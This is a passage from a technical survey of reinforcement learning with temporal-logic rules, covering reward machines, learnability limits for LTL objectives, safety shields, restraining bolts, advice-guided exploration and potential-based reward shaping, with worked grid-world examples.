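The usual remedy is to compile each rule separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a translator by Baier and McIlraith that turns a formula into a set of small automata. The set accepts a trace if every automaton in it does. Ten rules with three-state automata need 30 states in total, whereas a single automaton for all ten could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

This saves work in building the machines, but not necessarily in learning. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of machine states still faces up to 59,049 combinations at each position. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent learns a model of the grid alone and uses the machines only to steer exploration.

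Separate small machines preserve information that a combined one may discard. The smallest single DFA for the key rule and the nail rule together has four states, fewer than the six combinations of the separate machines' states. Every combination that contains v₁ rules out satisfying the combined formula, so all of them merge into one dead end. After a single step on nails, this DFA no longer records whether the agent has been to the key. That doesn't matter if the combined formula is the goal, since the agent has already failed. But if the formula is advice, the agent should still fetch the key, and the separate key machine still tracks that.

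Toro Icarte and colleagues apply the same idea within a rule. Their automata are nondeterministic, and a dead end appears as an empty set of current states. When the set becomes empty, the program restores the previous one, so the agent keeps getting warnings about nails after it first violates the nail rule.

### Reward machines

A DFA only accepts or rejects. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, which output rewards instead. In place of a DFA's accepting states, a reward machine has an output function that attaches a reward to every transition. In the general form, the output is a reward function, so the reward can also depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. There are also probabilistic versions.

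To turn the key-then-door DFA into a reward machine, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the move from u₁ to u₂ and 0 for everything else. If the reward were for being in u₂ instead, and the episode continued, the agent would collect it again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues ran into this problem with their medication robot, because once the patient has taken the pill after lunch, every longer trace also satisfies the formula. They changed the formula so that it holds only at the step when the patient first takes the pill.

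Because the program can read the whole machine, it can learn more from each step. Suppose a cleaning robot has to visit the sink and then the charger, and it wanders onto the charger before it has been to the sink. The step achieves nothing in the machine's current state, but it would have finished the task and earned the reward in the state that follows the sink visit. The program can work this out without another trial. For every machine state u, it looks up the next state and the reward, then adds the result to the agent's experience as if the robot had been in u, so a machine with three states yields three experiences from each real step.

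*Reward Machines* (2020) calls these counterfactual experiences. The 2018 paper's algorithm, QRM, similarly uses the machine's structure to learn a separate policy for each part of the task at the same time. Both methods converge to an optimal policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table. One of the two replay methods in Olivieri and colleagues' car-park experiment uses the same idea.

The convergence proof for counterfactual experiences assumes that the machine's state has no effect on how the environment behaves. The 7,500-state product breaks this assumption because only the machine's state records whether the agent has the key, and that determines whether the locked door opens. If an agent without the key bumps into the door and the program replays that step as if the machine were in u₁, the agent wrongly learns that the door stays shut even when it has the key. Before using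 this method, the designer has to put has(key) back into the environment's state, which doubles the product to 15,000 states, at least half of which can never occur.

### Tasks with no end

A task that requires a robot to keep returning to its charger forever has no last step, so acceptance needs a different definition. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often while reading the trace. For ALWAYS EVENTUALLY at(charger), the automaton needs only two states, "at the charger now", which is accepting, and "away".

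EVENTUALLY ALWAYS at(charger) is harder, because no finite stretch of behaviour shows that the robot has settled for good, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can express this rule. A deterministic Rabin automaton can, because its acceptance condition can also require that certain states are visited only finitely often. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) instead uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is often smaller. Its early transitions can be nondeterministic, but it is deterministic afterwards. Here, the nondeterministic choice is when to start requiring the robot to stay at the charger, and any later departure leads to a dead end. In the product, this choice becomes an extra action, so the agent learns when to take it.

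Rewards for such goals are easy to get wrong. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) recounts that Sadigh and colleagues first proposed such rewards in 2014, using Rabin automata, and that Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples to this way of translating formulas into rewards. Later schemes have adjustable parameters, such as a discount factor, and match the formula exactly only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

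Discounting causes part of the difficulty. Suppose one route always reaches a goal after 100 steps, and another reaches it after one step half the time and otherwise never does. The first route is more likely to satisfy the rule "eventually reach the goal". But with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, its expected discounted return is only 0.37, compared with 0.495 for the second. A larger γ can make the first route's return higher, but for any fixed γ below 1, the second route's return is higher again if the first route is long enough.

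### What no finite amount of experience can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a more basic limit in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, using the standard of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They showed that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense, across all environments, if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

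The core of the proof is a pair of tiny environments. The agent starts in a state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen a move out of the starting state, it cannot tell which environment it is in, so its choice is a coin toss. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

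N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so no number of samples is safe for every environment.

This result doesn't apply to discounted rewards because discounting reduces the value of a distant goal to nearly zero. With p at one in a million, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the right action has a value of about 0.0001 and the wrong one has a value of 0, so either choice is within any reasonable tolerance of the best.

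The same pair of environments rules out a guarantee for "never enter the trap". On infinite traces, both "key, then door" and "never step on nails" are therefore in the unlearnable class. But if every episode stops by step 500, 500 steps are enough to decide whether any LTLf rule was satisfied, so the positive half of the theorem applies. The negative half does not determine how well agents do in ordinary environments. Yang, Littman and Carbin ran several published algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001. All could learn the task, but they needed far more samples as p fell.

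### Replies to the limit

Some replies give the algorithm extra knowledge about the environment. Perez and colleagues supply a recurrence time, roughly how long the agent has to act before its behaviour shows the pattern it will repeat forever. With it, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time, but the bound can be too large to be useful. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps.

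*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes that the smallest probability is known, but its method limits the total shortfall during learning. The average shortfall per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes cut it to about a tenth. In a small grid, the method converged in fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm. A third option is to start from a probability distribution over possible environments. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that this took fewer samples than a traditional model-free method on finite and infinite tasks.

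Other approaches drop the deadline and require only that the agent is right eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) takes this approach, translating formulas into average reward per step, which does not favour early rewards. The translation cannot work with an ordinary reward function. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. With an ordinary reward function, a car that makes one visit and then stays home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves, because one trip does not change an infinite average. A reward machine with the states "no visits", "one visit" and "more" distinguishes the two cars by giving a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state.

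*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as limited to finite-horizon properties, which is true if the machine gives reward for completing a finite task. The petrol example shows that the same kind of machine can handle an endless task if the agent maximizes average reward, and the 2024 paper proves this for every LTL formula. The general machine has to record every transition seen so far, because the agent doesn't know which transitions are possible, and this makes the machine exponentially large. The learning algorithm then solves a series of discounted problems with γ = 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its policies are optimal from some point on, but there is no way to tell when that point has been reached.

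Many average-reward methods also need every state to be reachable from every other. A dead end in the automaton violates this condition, even if the agent can move freely in the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) considers only goals that remain achievable whatever has happened so far, such as returning to the charger again and again forever. For these goals it constructs reward machines that keep the product connected, so the agent can learn in a single run without resets. The nail rule does not qualify, because one misstep breaks it permanently.

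In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) avoid rewards and instead guess a lower bound on the unknown transition probabilities. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and uses the same number as its tolerance and failure rate. Eventually the assumption is true and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next-best one, so any policy within the tolerance of optimal must be optimal. They present this as stronger than the average-reward result, although that paper's theorem also guarantees optimal policies from some stage on. They add a description of that stage in terms of the environment's probabilities, and a working program.

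The program was tested on nine standard benchmarks, with ten runs each. The policy typically reached its final quality by stage 2. On the one benchmark described in detail, the program's upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16, so for most of the run the policy was optimal but the program could not confirm it.

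## Deciding how binding a rule is

An automaton keeps track of a rule, but the designer has to decide separately how binding the rule is. For example, if the nail machine is in v₀ and the agent's next step leads onto nails, the training program could stop the agent, withhold a bonus, or let it carry on, all with the same formula.

Apart from shaping, which pays for partial progress, designers have four main options.

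| Use of the rule | What the program does | If the rule is right | If it is incomplete | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ends an episode once the rule settles the outcome | The agent learns faster and finds the same best policy | The agent learns faster only where the rule applies | The agent may never try the best route |
| Constraint | Blocks actions that could break the rule | The agent never breaks the rule, even in training | Dangers outside the rule remain | The best policy may be out of reach |
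| Added reward | Pays the agent for satisfying the rule | The agent complies if the pay covers the cost | The agent may earn the pay in an unwanted way | The agent learns the wrong task |
| Advice | Tries recommended steps first | The agent finds a good policy sooner | Dangers outside the rule remain | The agent starts badly but can recover |

The last column matters because even researchers who know LTL often write wrong rules.

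### As a fact

If a rule is a fact about the environment, the program can stop an episode as soon as the rule determines its outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023) represents such facts as arrows between formulas. An arrow from φ to ψ means ALWAYS (if φ, then ψ). A person supplies the arrows here, although programs can also learn such formulas from data. The arrows compile into a causal automaton, which runs alongside the automaton for the task.

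The introductory example is a farmer who has one valuable seed and wants a tree. Planting the seed produces a tree the next year, while selling it will never bring in enough money to buy one. An ordinary learner has to play both choices through to the end. With the diagram, the program ends the episode as soon as the farmer plants or sells, giving a reward only for planting.

Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, extend the idea to tasks in which chance affects the reward. In their main example, a robot in a 5-by-5 grid has to bring either coffee or soda to an office. Soda earns 1 point. Good coffee also earns 1, but 10% of the time the machine produces bad coffee, which earns only 0.1, so coffee is worth 0.91 on average. Judging by the task alone, the robot should fetch soda.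 But the soda lies beyond a one-way door, and a flower pot that the robot must not knock over blocks the only way on to the office. Two facts record this:

ALWAYS (if soda, then (NOT office) WEAK UNTIL flowerpot)

ALWAYS (if flowerpot, then ALWAYS NOT office).

The task is a probabilistic reward machine, which is a reward machine with random transitions. When the robot gets coffee, the machine moves to the stage "good coffee" with probability 0.9 and to "bad coffee" with probability 0.1.

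1. It forms the product of the reward machine and the causal automaton. The product pays the usual rewards, except that a move that contradicts a fact pays a number m, which is −1 minus the largest reward (ignoring its sign) minus the largest value of any stage. Here m = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so low that no later gain could make up for it.
2. It computes the best-case value of every stage u:

   v(u) = max over ℓ of Σ τ(u, ℓ, u′) (r + γ v(u′)).

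Here ℓ ranges over the sets of propositions that might be true at the next step, τ(u, ℓ, u′) is the probability of moving to stage u′, and r is the reward for that move. The calculation needs no map because it assumes the robot can make any propositions true.
3. It repeats the calculation with every ordinary reward negated and m unchanged, then negates the result to get the worst-case value.
4. It ends the episode at any stage where both values are zero.

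Without discounting, the values in the example are:

| Stage | Best case | Worst case | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.91 | 0 | Continues |
| Robot has good coffee | 1 | 0 | Continues |
| Robot has bad coffee | 0.1 | 0 | Continues |
| Robot has soda | 0 | 0 | Ends |

The worst case for the coffee stages is 0 because the robot might never go to the office. Without the two facts, the best case for soda would be 1, and the robot would have to learn by repeated failure that the soda route cannot succeed.

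The worst-case value must also be checked because a stage with a best-case value of zero may still expose the agent to losses. Ending the episode there would spare the agent those losses and could lead it to prefer a bad route. Requiring both values to be zero avoids this but is very strict. In the key-and-door grid, the agent loses a point at every step, so no unfinished episode would qualify, even a hopeless one.

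Corazza and colleagues compared the method with QRM, the reward-machine algorithm described above, on four small grid tasks, averaging results over 20 runs. In one task, the agent could open four doors in any order, but the fourth was a trap, so it had to come last. Attempts to open the second door also led to the trap 10% of the time. The agents with causal knowledge learned faster in all four tasks.

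Paliwal and colleagues had earlier measured gains of about 1.5 times in a small office grid and about 3 times in a larger one, over 10 runs each. In the larger office, the agent needed two keys, and collecting the second before the first made the first unreachable, so there were more hopeless episodes that the facts could be used to end early. The researchers wrote the facts for each task to match a map they had designed.

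### Why the fact has to be true

Corazza and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an optimal policy if every sequence of labels the environment can produce satisfies the diagram. In the proof, they treat the method as three changes to the reward machine. Adding the causal automaton's state to the agent's state is harmless even if the facts are false, because it only gives the agent extra information. Giving a reward of −3 for a move that contradicts a fact is harmless only if no such move can happen. Ending episodes early is harmless only if the calculated best and worst cases bound the future reward. The calculation leaves out every future that the facts exclude, so false facts can make these bounds wrong.

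If someone removes the flower pot after the designer has written the facts, soda becomes the better choice, with a reward of 1 instead of 0.91. But the program still ends every episode in which the robot picks up soda, so the robot learns that soda is worth nothing and chooses coffee. More training does not help, because every episode that could reveal the mistake ends before the robot reaches the office.

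Leaving out a fact only slows learning. A robot without the flower-pot facts explores the soda route as usual and takes longer to find the same policy.

Corazza and colleagues say it would be useful for the method to withstand mistaken or even malicious input, but they tested it only with redundant facts. When they added an automaton that carried no information and made the product five times larger, the robot learned just as quickly. This suggests that redundant facts don't slow learning, but they didn't test the effect of false ones.

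A diagram can include false statements that look true. In one of Paliwal and colleagues' tests, a pedestrian has to press a button, wait for the crossing light and then cross the road. The light comes on at random, after 100 steps on average. The diagram contains two statements: the light eventually comes on after the agent presses the button, and the agent crosses exactly when the light is on. Together they imply that the agent will succeed once it presses the button, so the program gives the reward at that point.

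The second statement describes the agent's behaviour, not the road. It is true in the test only because, after the button press, the researchers let the agent only wait while the light is off and only cross when it comes on. An agent free to stand still at a lit crossing would earn the reward for crossing even if it never crossed. The first statement can also fail if the episode has a time limit, and Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then predict the wrong reward.

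### As a constraint

A shield is a program that stops the agent from taking any action that could lead to breaking a rule, whereas a penalty or a shaped reward only makes such an action less attractive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training, using a rule and a simplified model of the environment.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent's job is to save energy.

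Suppose the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 94 litres. In three seconds, up to 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out, which would fill the tank to its limit. The agent breaks no rule by opening the valve, but from then on it can't be sure of avoiding an overflow. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

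To find these limits, the program treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and the environment, as an opponent, chooses everything else. It first marks the states where the rule is already broken. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until no more states can be marked. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the program produced the shield in less than a second.

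This method works for safety rules, such as ALWAYS NOT at(nail), whose violation always shows after a finite number of steps. EVENTUALLY at(key) is not a safety rule on an infinite trace, because an agent that has not yet found the key may still find it. For that kind of rule, a shield can at most keep the agent out of places from which it cannot reach the key.

**Where to put the shield.** A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and does not know about the shield. During training, though, the program must decide what the agent learns from an action that was replaced. It can penalise the unsafe choice or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still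 choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

A shield needs a model of everything the environment might do, but the model doesn't have to include how likely each event is, and it can leave out whatever has no bearing on safety. A shield for the nail rule needs the position of every nail and the effect of every move, but it can ignore the key and the door. This is still far more than an automaton contains. Alshiekh and colleagues call needing such a model the main downside of their approach, and consider it unavoidable because nothing else could determine which actions are safe.

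If the environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. The shield then allows every action from that point on, which is when the designer has most reason to worry.

The experiments covered two robot grids, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. In the tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

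The setup of the post-posed shield affected what the agents learned. In the larger grid, the agent had to avoid another robot that circled the centre. It found the shortest path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one, and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. When it submitted a single action or was penalised for unsafe ones, it settled on a longer route. In the smaller grid, an agent with no shield but a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum score.

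Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. But it converges only to the best policy that the shield allows. If a row of nails crosses the whole room, an agent with a nail shield can never reach the key. The shield saves the agent 9 points but prevents it from earning the 1,000 points at the door.

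### Shields in 2025 and 2026

Absolute safety is often impossible. A drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough, so a shield that requires certainty may block every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that tolerate some risk. The designer chooses a number of steps h and a probability limit ε. An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of a violation within h steps at or below ε.

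They tested this with a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings. At each step, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with limits of 0%, 3% and 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take a short, narrow gap between buildings. The 0% shield forced it to fly all the way around, which lowered its final reward. With the 3% and 5% shields, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With these shields, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the 0% shield.

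The tolerance doesn't cap the total risk of a task, because it applies to each decision separately. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task that has a 10% risk limit. At every step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield always allows the risky action, because the agent could take the safe one from then on and stay within the limit. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

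The guarantees also depend on how accurate the model and the labels are. A shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle. The same weakness let Li and colleagues' simulated car reverse through red lights.

Shields can also slow learning, since an agent that never experiences danger may understand its task less well. Model size also limits their use. The best current methods handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more. Researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and autonomous driving.

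Recent work tries to make the model easier to build and solve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Its method estimates a range for each probability from samples and builds a shield that is safe even for the worst values in those ranges. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence, and the agent's return improves as more samples arrive. However, collecting the samples may itself be dangerous.

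*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. It splits the model into connected parts that a computer can process in parallel. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TEMPESTPY, a tool that computes a shield and applies it during or after training. The user still has to supply a simplified model, a safety rule and a risk limit.

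### As an added reward

The restraining bolt, which Verma and colleagues later adapted to noisy labels, needs no model at all. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took the name from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. Their version is gentler, because it only pays the agent for satisfying rules. If rule i is worth rᵢ, the agent's reward for a step is

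R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over all rules whose automaton is now in an accepting state,

where R is the ordinary reward. The bolt also tells the agent which state each automaton is in, so the agent can choose different actions at different stages of a rule.

The bolt can use information that the agent lacks. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where people are, but it can't recognise individuals or remember whom it has served. Without a bolt, it learns to bring any item to the nearest person. The bolt's rule is to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The bolt's own sensors supply identities and ages, and the robot receives only the automaton's state and the reward.

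The agent obeys a rule only when the bonus outweighs the reward it loses by obeying. The 100-point bonus from the previous section made a detour of up to 108 extra steps around the nails worthwhile. If the only route that avoids the nails is 150 steps longer, the agent crosses them and gives up the bonus, which is the best choice under its rewards. A designer who wants the agent to obey in every case has to set the bonus above the most reward the agent could lose by obeying, which is hard to know in advance. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the choice of scale as outside the scope of their paper and aim for behaviour that conforms "as much as possible".

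If the bonus for following a rule is large enough, the agent learns to follow the rule even if it contains a mistake. For example, if the designer leaves out a NOT and gives a large bonus for EVENTUALLY at(nail), the agent learns to visit a nail, and further training makes it better at this.

De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton states, without access to the bolt's observations. One step of the proof drops the bolt's current observations because the automaton's next state does not depend on them directly, but those observations may still help predict what happens next.

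For example, suppose that a bolt rewards a cleaning robot for visiting its charger when the battery is low, and only the bolt has access to the battery level. The automaton stays in its first state until the robot earns the reward, so the robot gets the same information whether the battery is full or nearly low, although it should keep cleaning in the first case and head for the charger in the second. The theorem therefore also requires that the robot's own observations and the automaton states together contain everything relevant to the future.

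The experiments used the party, the game Breakout and a children's game in which a robot visits coloured squares in order. In Breakout, the rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for a paddle that could only move and for one that could also shoot, and each agent learned its own way of following the rule. Training took five minutes for the paddle that could shoot, on a wall of 24 bricks, and an hour for the one that couldn't, on a wall of 20.

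These results show that the method can work, but not how reliably. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that the agent would always find a policy that followed the rule, though not necessarily the best such policy. They also sped up training with unspecified rewards for progress through the automaton, so the experiments don't show how well an agent learns when the bolt rewards it only for satisfying the rule.

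### As advice

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the rule only to guide exploration, without changing the rewards or the available actions. Their agent is a variant of R-MAX, which always heads for the nearest untried action.

Advice such as "get the key" is useless to an agent that has no idea how to get closer to a key. The designer therefore supplies a background-knowledge function, which estimates how many more steps the agent would need to make a proposition true if it took a given action now. In the grid, the estimate for reaching an object is

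horizontal distance + vertical distance + Δ,

where Δ is −1 if the action points towards the object and 1 if it does not. If the key is three squares to the right, the estimate is 2 for a step to the right and 4 for a step to the left, even if there is a wall in the way. For *not* being at an object, it is 1 if the action would lead straight onto the object and 0 otherwise.

The program extends these estimates to longer formulas by taking the larger of the two estimates for "φ AND ψ" and the smaller for "φ OR ψ". The estimate for AND can be far too low. If two objects are each 10 steps from the agent in opposite directions, the estimate for being at both is about 10, although the agent can never be in two places at once.

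At every step, the program derives two formulas from the automata.

- The guidance formula describes what would bring a rule closer to acceptance. It joins the conditions on all useful transitions with OR. For "key, then door", it starts as at(key), and at(door) joins it once the agent has the key.
- The warning formula describes what the next step must satisfy to avoid a dead end. For the nail rule, it is NOT at(nail).

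The agent considers every untried action it knows how to reach, except those predicted to violate the warning formula. It takes the one with the lowest estimate for the guidance formula, choosing the nearest if several tie. If all the reachable untried actions are predicted to violate the warning formula, the agent ignores that formula and takes the action with the lowest guidance estimate.

Suppose one untried action is 2 steps away and has an estimate of 15 steps to the key, while another is 8 steps away and has an estimate of 3. Plain R-MAX goes to the first, and the advised agent goes to the second. If the second would put the agent on nails, the advised agent goes to the first instead.

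Advice changes the order of exploration but not what the agent eventually learns, because the agent keeps going until it has tried everything it can reach. In a deterministic environment, each action always has the same effect in the same state, so a single trial reveals that effect. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that the agent finds an optimal policy after enough steps, whatever the advice. When effects are partly random, an earlier version of the work, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stated that the policy would be near-optimal, but the 2018 paper presents this only as an expectation that needs further study.

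### What good and bad advice did

The first test used the 25-by-50 version of the grid, with 20 trials for each piece of advice. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the best policy the agent could compute from what it had learned.

Given the advice "get the key, then go to the door", the agent quickly found a policy that took the shortest route to the key and the door. Because that route crossed nails, its return was below the best possible, and the agent improved on it only later. If the advice had been the complete description of the task, the agent would have had no reason to improve. Toro Icarte and colleagues take this as a warning against enforcing even well-meant advice.

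They also tried deliberately bad advice, advising the agent to step on every nail. The agent started poorly but still converged to an optimal policy. The earlier version reports similar results on another map, where the advice directed the agent to a place far from any good route.

Good advice also slowed the search for an optimal policy. Plain R-MAX began badly, but it found an optimal policy sooner than agents advised to "get the key" or "get the key, then go to the door". It tries whatever is nearest, so it wastes few steps walking through places it already knows. An advised agent heads for the key first and must later return to try everything it skipped. The grid has 1,250 positions, the agent either has the key or does not, and there are four actions, so there are at most 1,250 × 2 × 4 = 10,000 combinations to try. The agent can try them all within a training run, so an efficient sweep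 of the grid does well.

Each of the ten harder maps had about 70 holes per room, as well as 12 cookies, which earned the agent 10 points each and then disappeared. The state has to record which cookies are left, so the 2,500 positions become more than 10 million states, even before counting keys and doors, and no agent could visit them all in 50,000 steps.

The researchers ran five trials for each piece of advice on each map:

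| Advice | Result within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | The agent never reached the last door |
| Get every key and then go to a door | The agent always fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| Avoid nails and holes | Better than either of the above |
| Both pieces of advice | Among the best results |
| Both, and collect the cookies | Among the best results |

The second row shows how an incomplete set of rules can fail. "Get every key and then go to a door" is true, relevant and correctly translated, but the agent gained little from it until the designer's rules also covered the holes. The distance estimates made the problem worse because they direct the agent straight toward the key, regardless of what lies in between.

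The comparison with plain R-MAX also overstates the benefit of the advice. The background-knowledge function needs an object's position to estimate the distance to it, and the advice about nails and holes covers all of them. The advised agent therefore knew where every hazard was, whereas the plain agent had to find each one by stepping on it. Part of the improvement comes from knowing these positions rather than from the advice itself. This knowledge also made "avoid nails and holes" work much like a shield with a perfect one-step model, except that the agent could override it when nothing else was left to try.

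The guarantee that the agent will recover from bad advice is also less useful on these maps, because it depends on the agent trying every reachable action. The agent recovered from the nail advice in a grid small enough to explore fully. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested only helpful advice on the harder maps, so it is unknown how an agent with misleading advice would do when it has time to explore only a small part of the environment.

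Their experiments with random movement used another algorithm, MBIE-EB, which gives untried actions a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries them more often. The poster that accompanied the earlier version reports that advice helped in this setting as well. However, the method adds the advice to the agent's value estimates. It gives a weight of α to the advice and replaces the reward R for each step with

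(1 − α)R − α.

With α = ½, the agent still loses 1 point for an ordinary step, but it loses 5.5 points instead of 10 for a step on nails. The extra penalty for a nail falls from 9 points to 4.5, so an agent that would have made a six-step detour to avoid one now walks across it. If α stays above zero, the advice changes which policy is best, and the agent can no longer learn to disregard it.

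## Building a shaped reward that does not change the goal

An extra reward can change the best policy far more drastically than the advice term in MBIE-EB does. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task can drop the key and pick it up again. Reaching the door earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 50 each time the agent picks up the key. With γ = 0.9, an agent that picks up the key immediately and reaches the door two steps later has a return of 50 + 0.9² × 100 = 131. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again earns 50 on every second step:

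50 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 50 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 263.

The best policy is now to stay with the key and never go to the door. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 2,513 and the trip to the door only 148.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) created such a loop by accident in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

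### Rewarding changes in potential

Both loops pay because the agent can undo its progress for free and then earn the same reward again. Ng and colleagues remove the profit by charging for the undoing. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that, whatever numbers the designer chooses, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original one.

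The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. A policy that falls 3 points short of the best in the shaped task also falls 3 points short in the original. (Tasks judged by average reward per step need a separate argument.)

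Ng and colleagues proved the theorem another way, using action values. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the original task, its value in the shaped task is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

They also proved that if an extra reward does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Other forms may still preserve the best policy in a particular environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes several newer methods that also preserve it under extra conditions. One gives the agent a bonus for exploring and subtracts all of it by the end of the episode.

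To repair the key bonus, the designer can give the potential 0 to every state without the key, 50 to every state with it, and 0 to the end of the episode. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are:

| What the agent does | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the key | 0 | 50 | 0.9 × 50 − 0 = +45 |
| Keeps the key for one step | 50 | 50 | 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 |
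| Drops the key | 50 | 0 | 0 − 50 = −50 |
| Finishes at the door | 50 | 0 | 0 − 50 = −50 |

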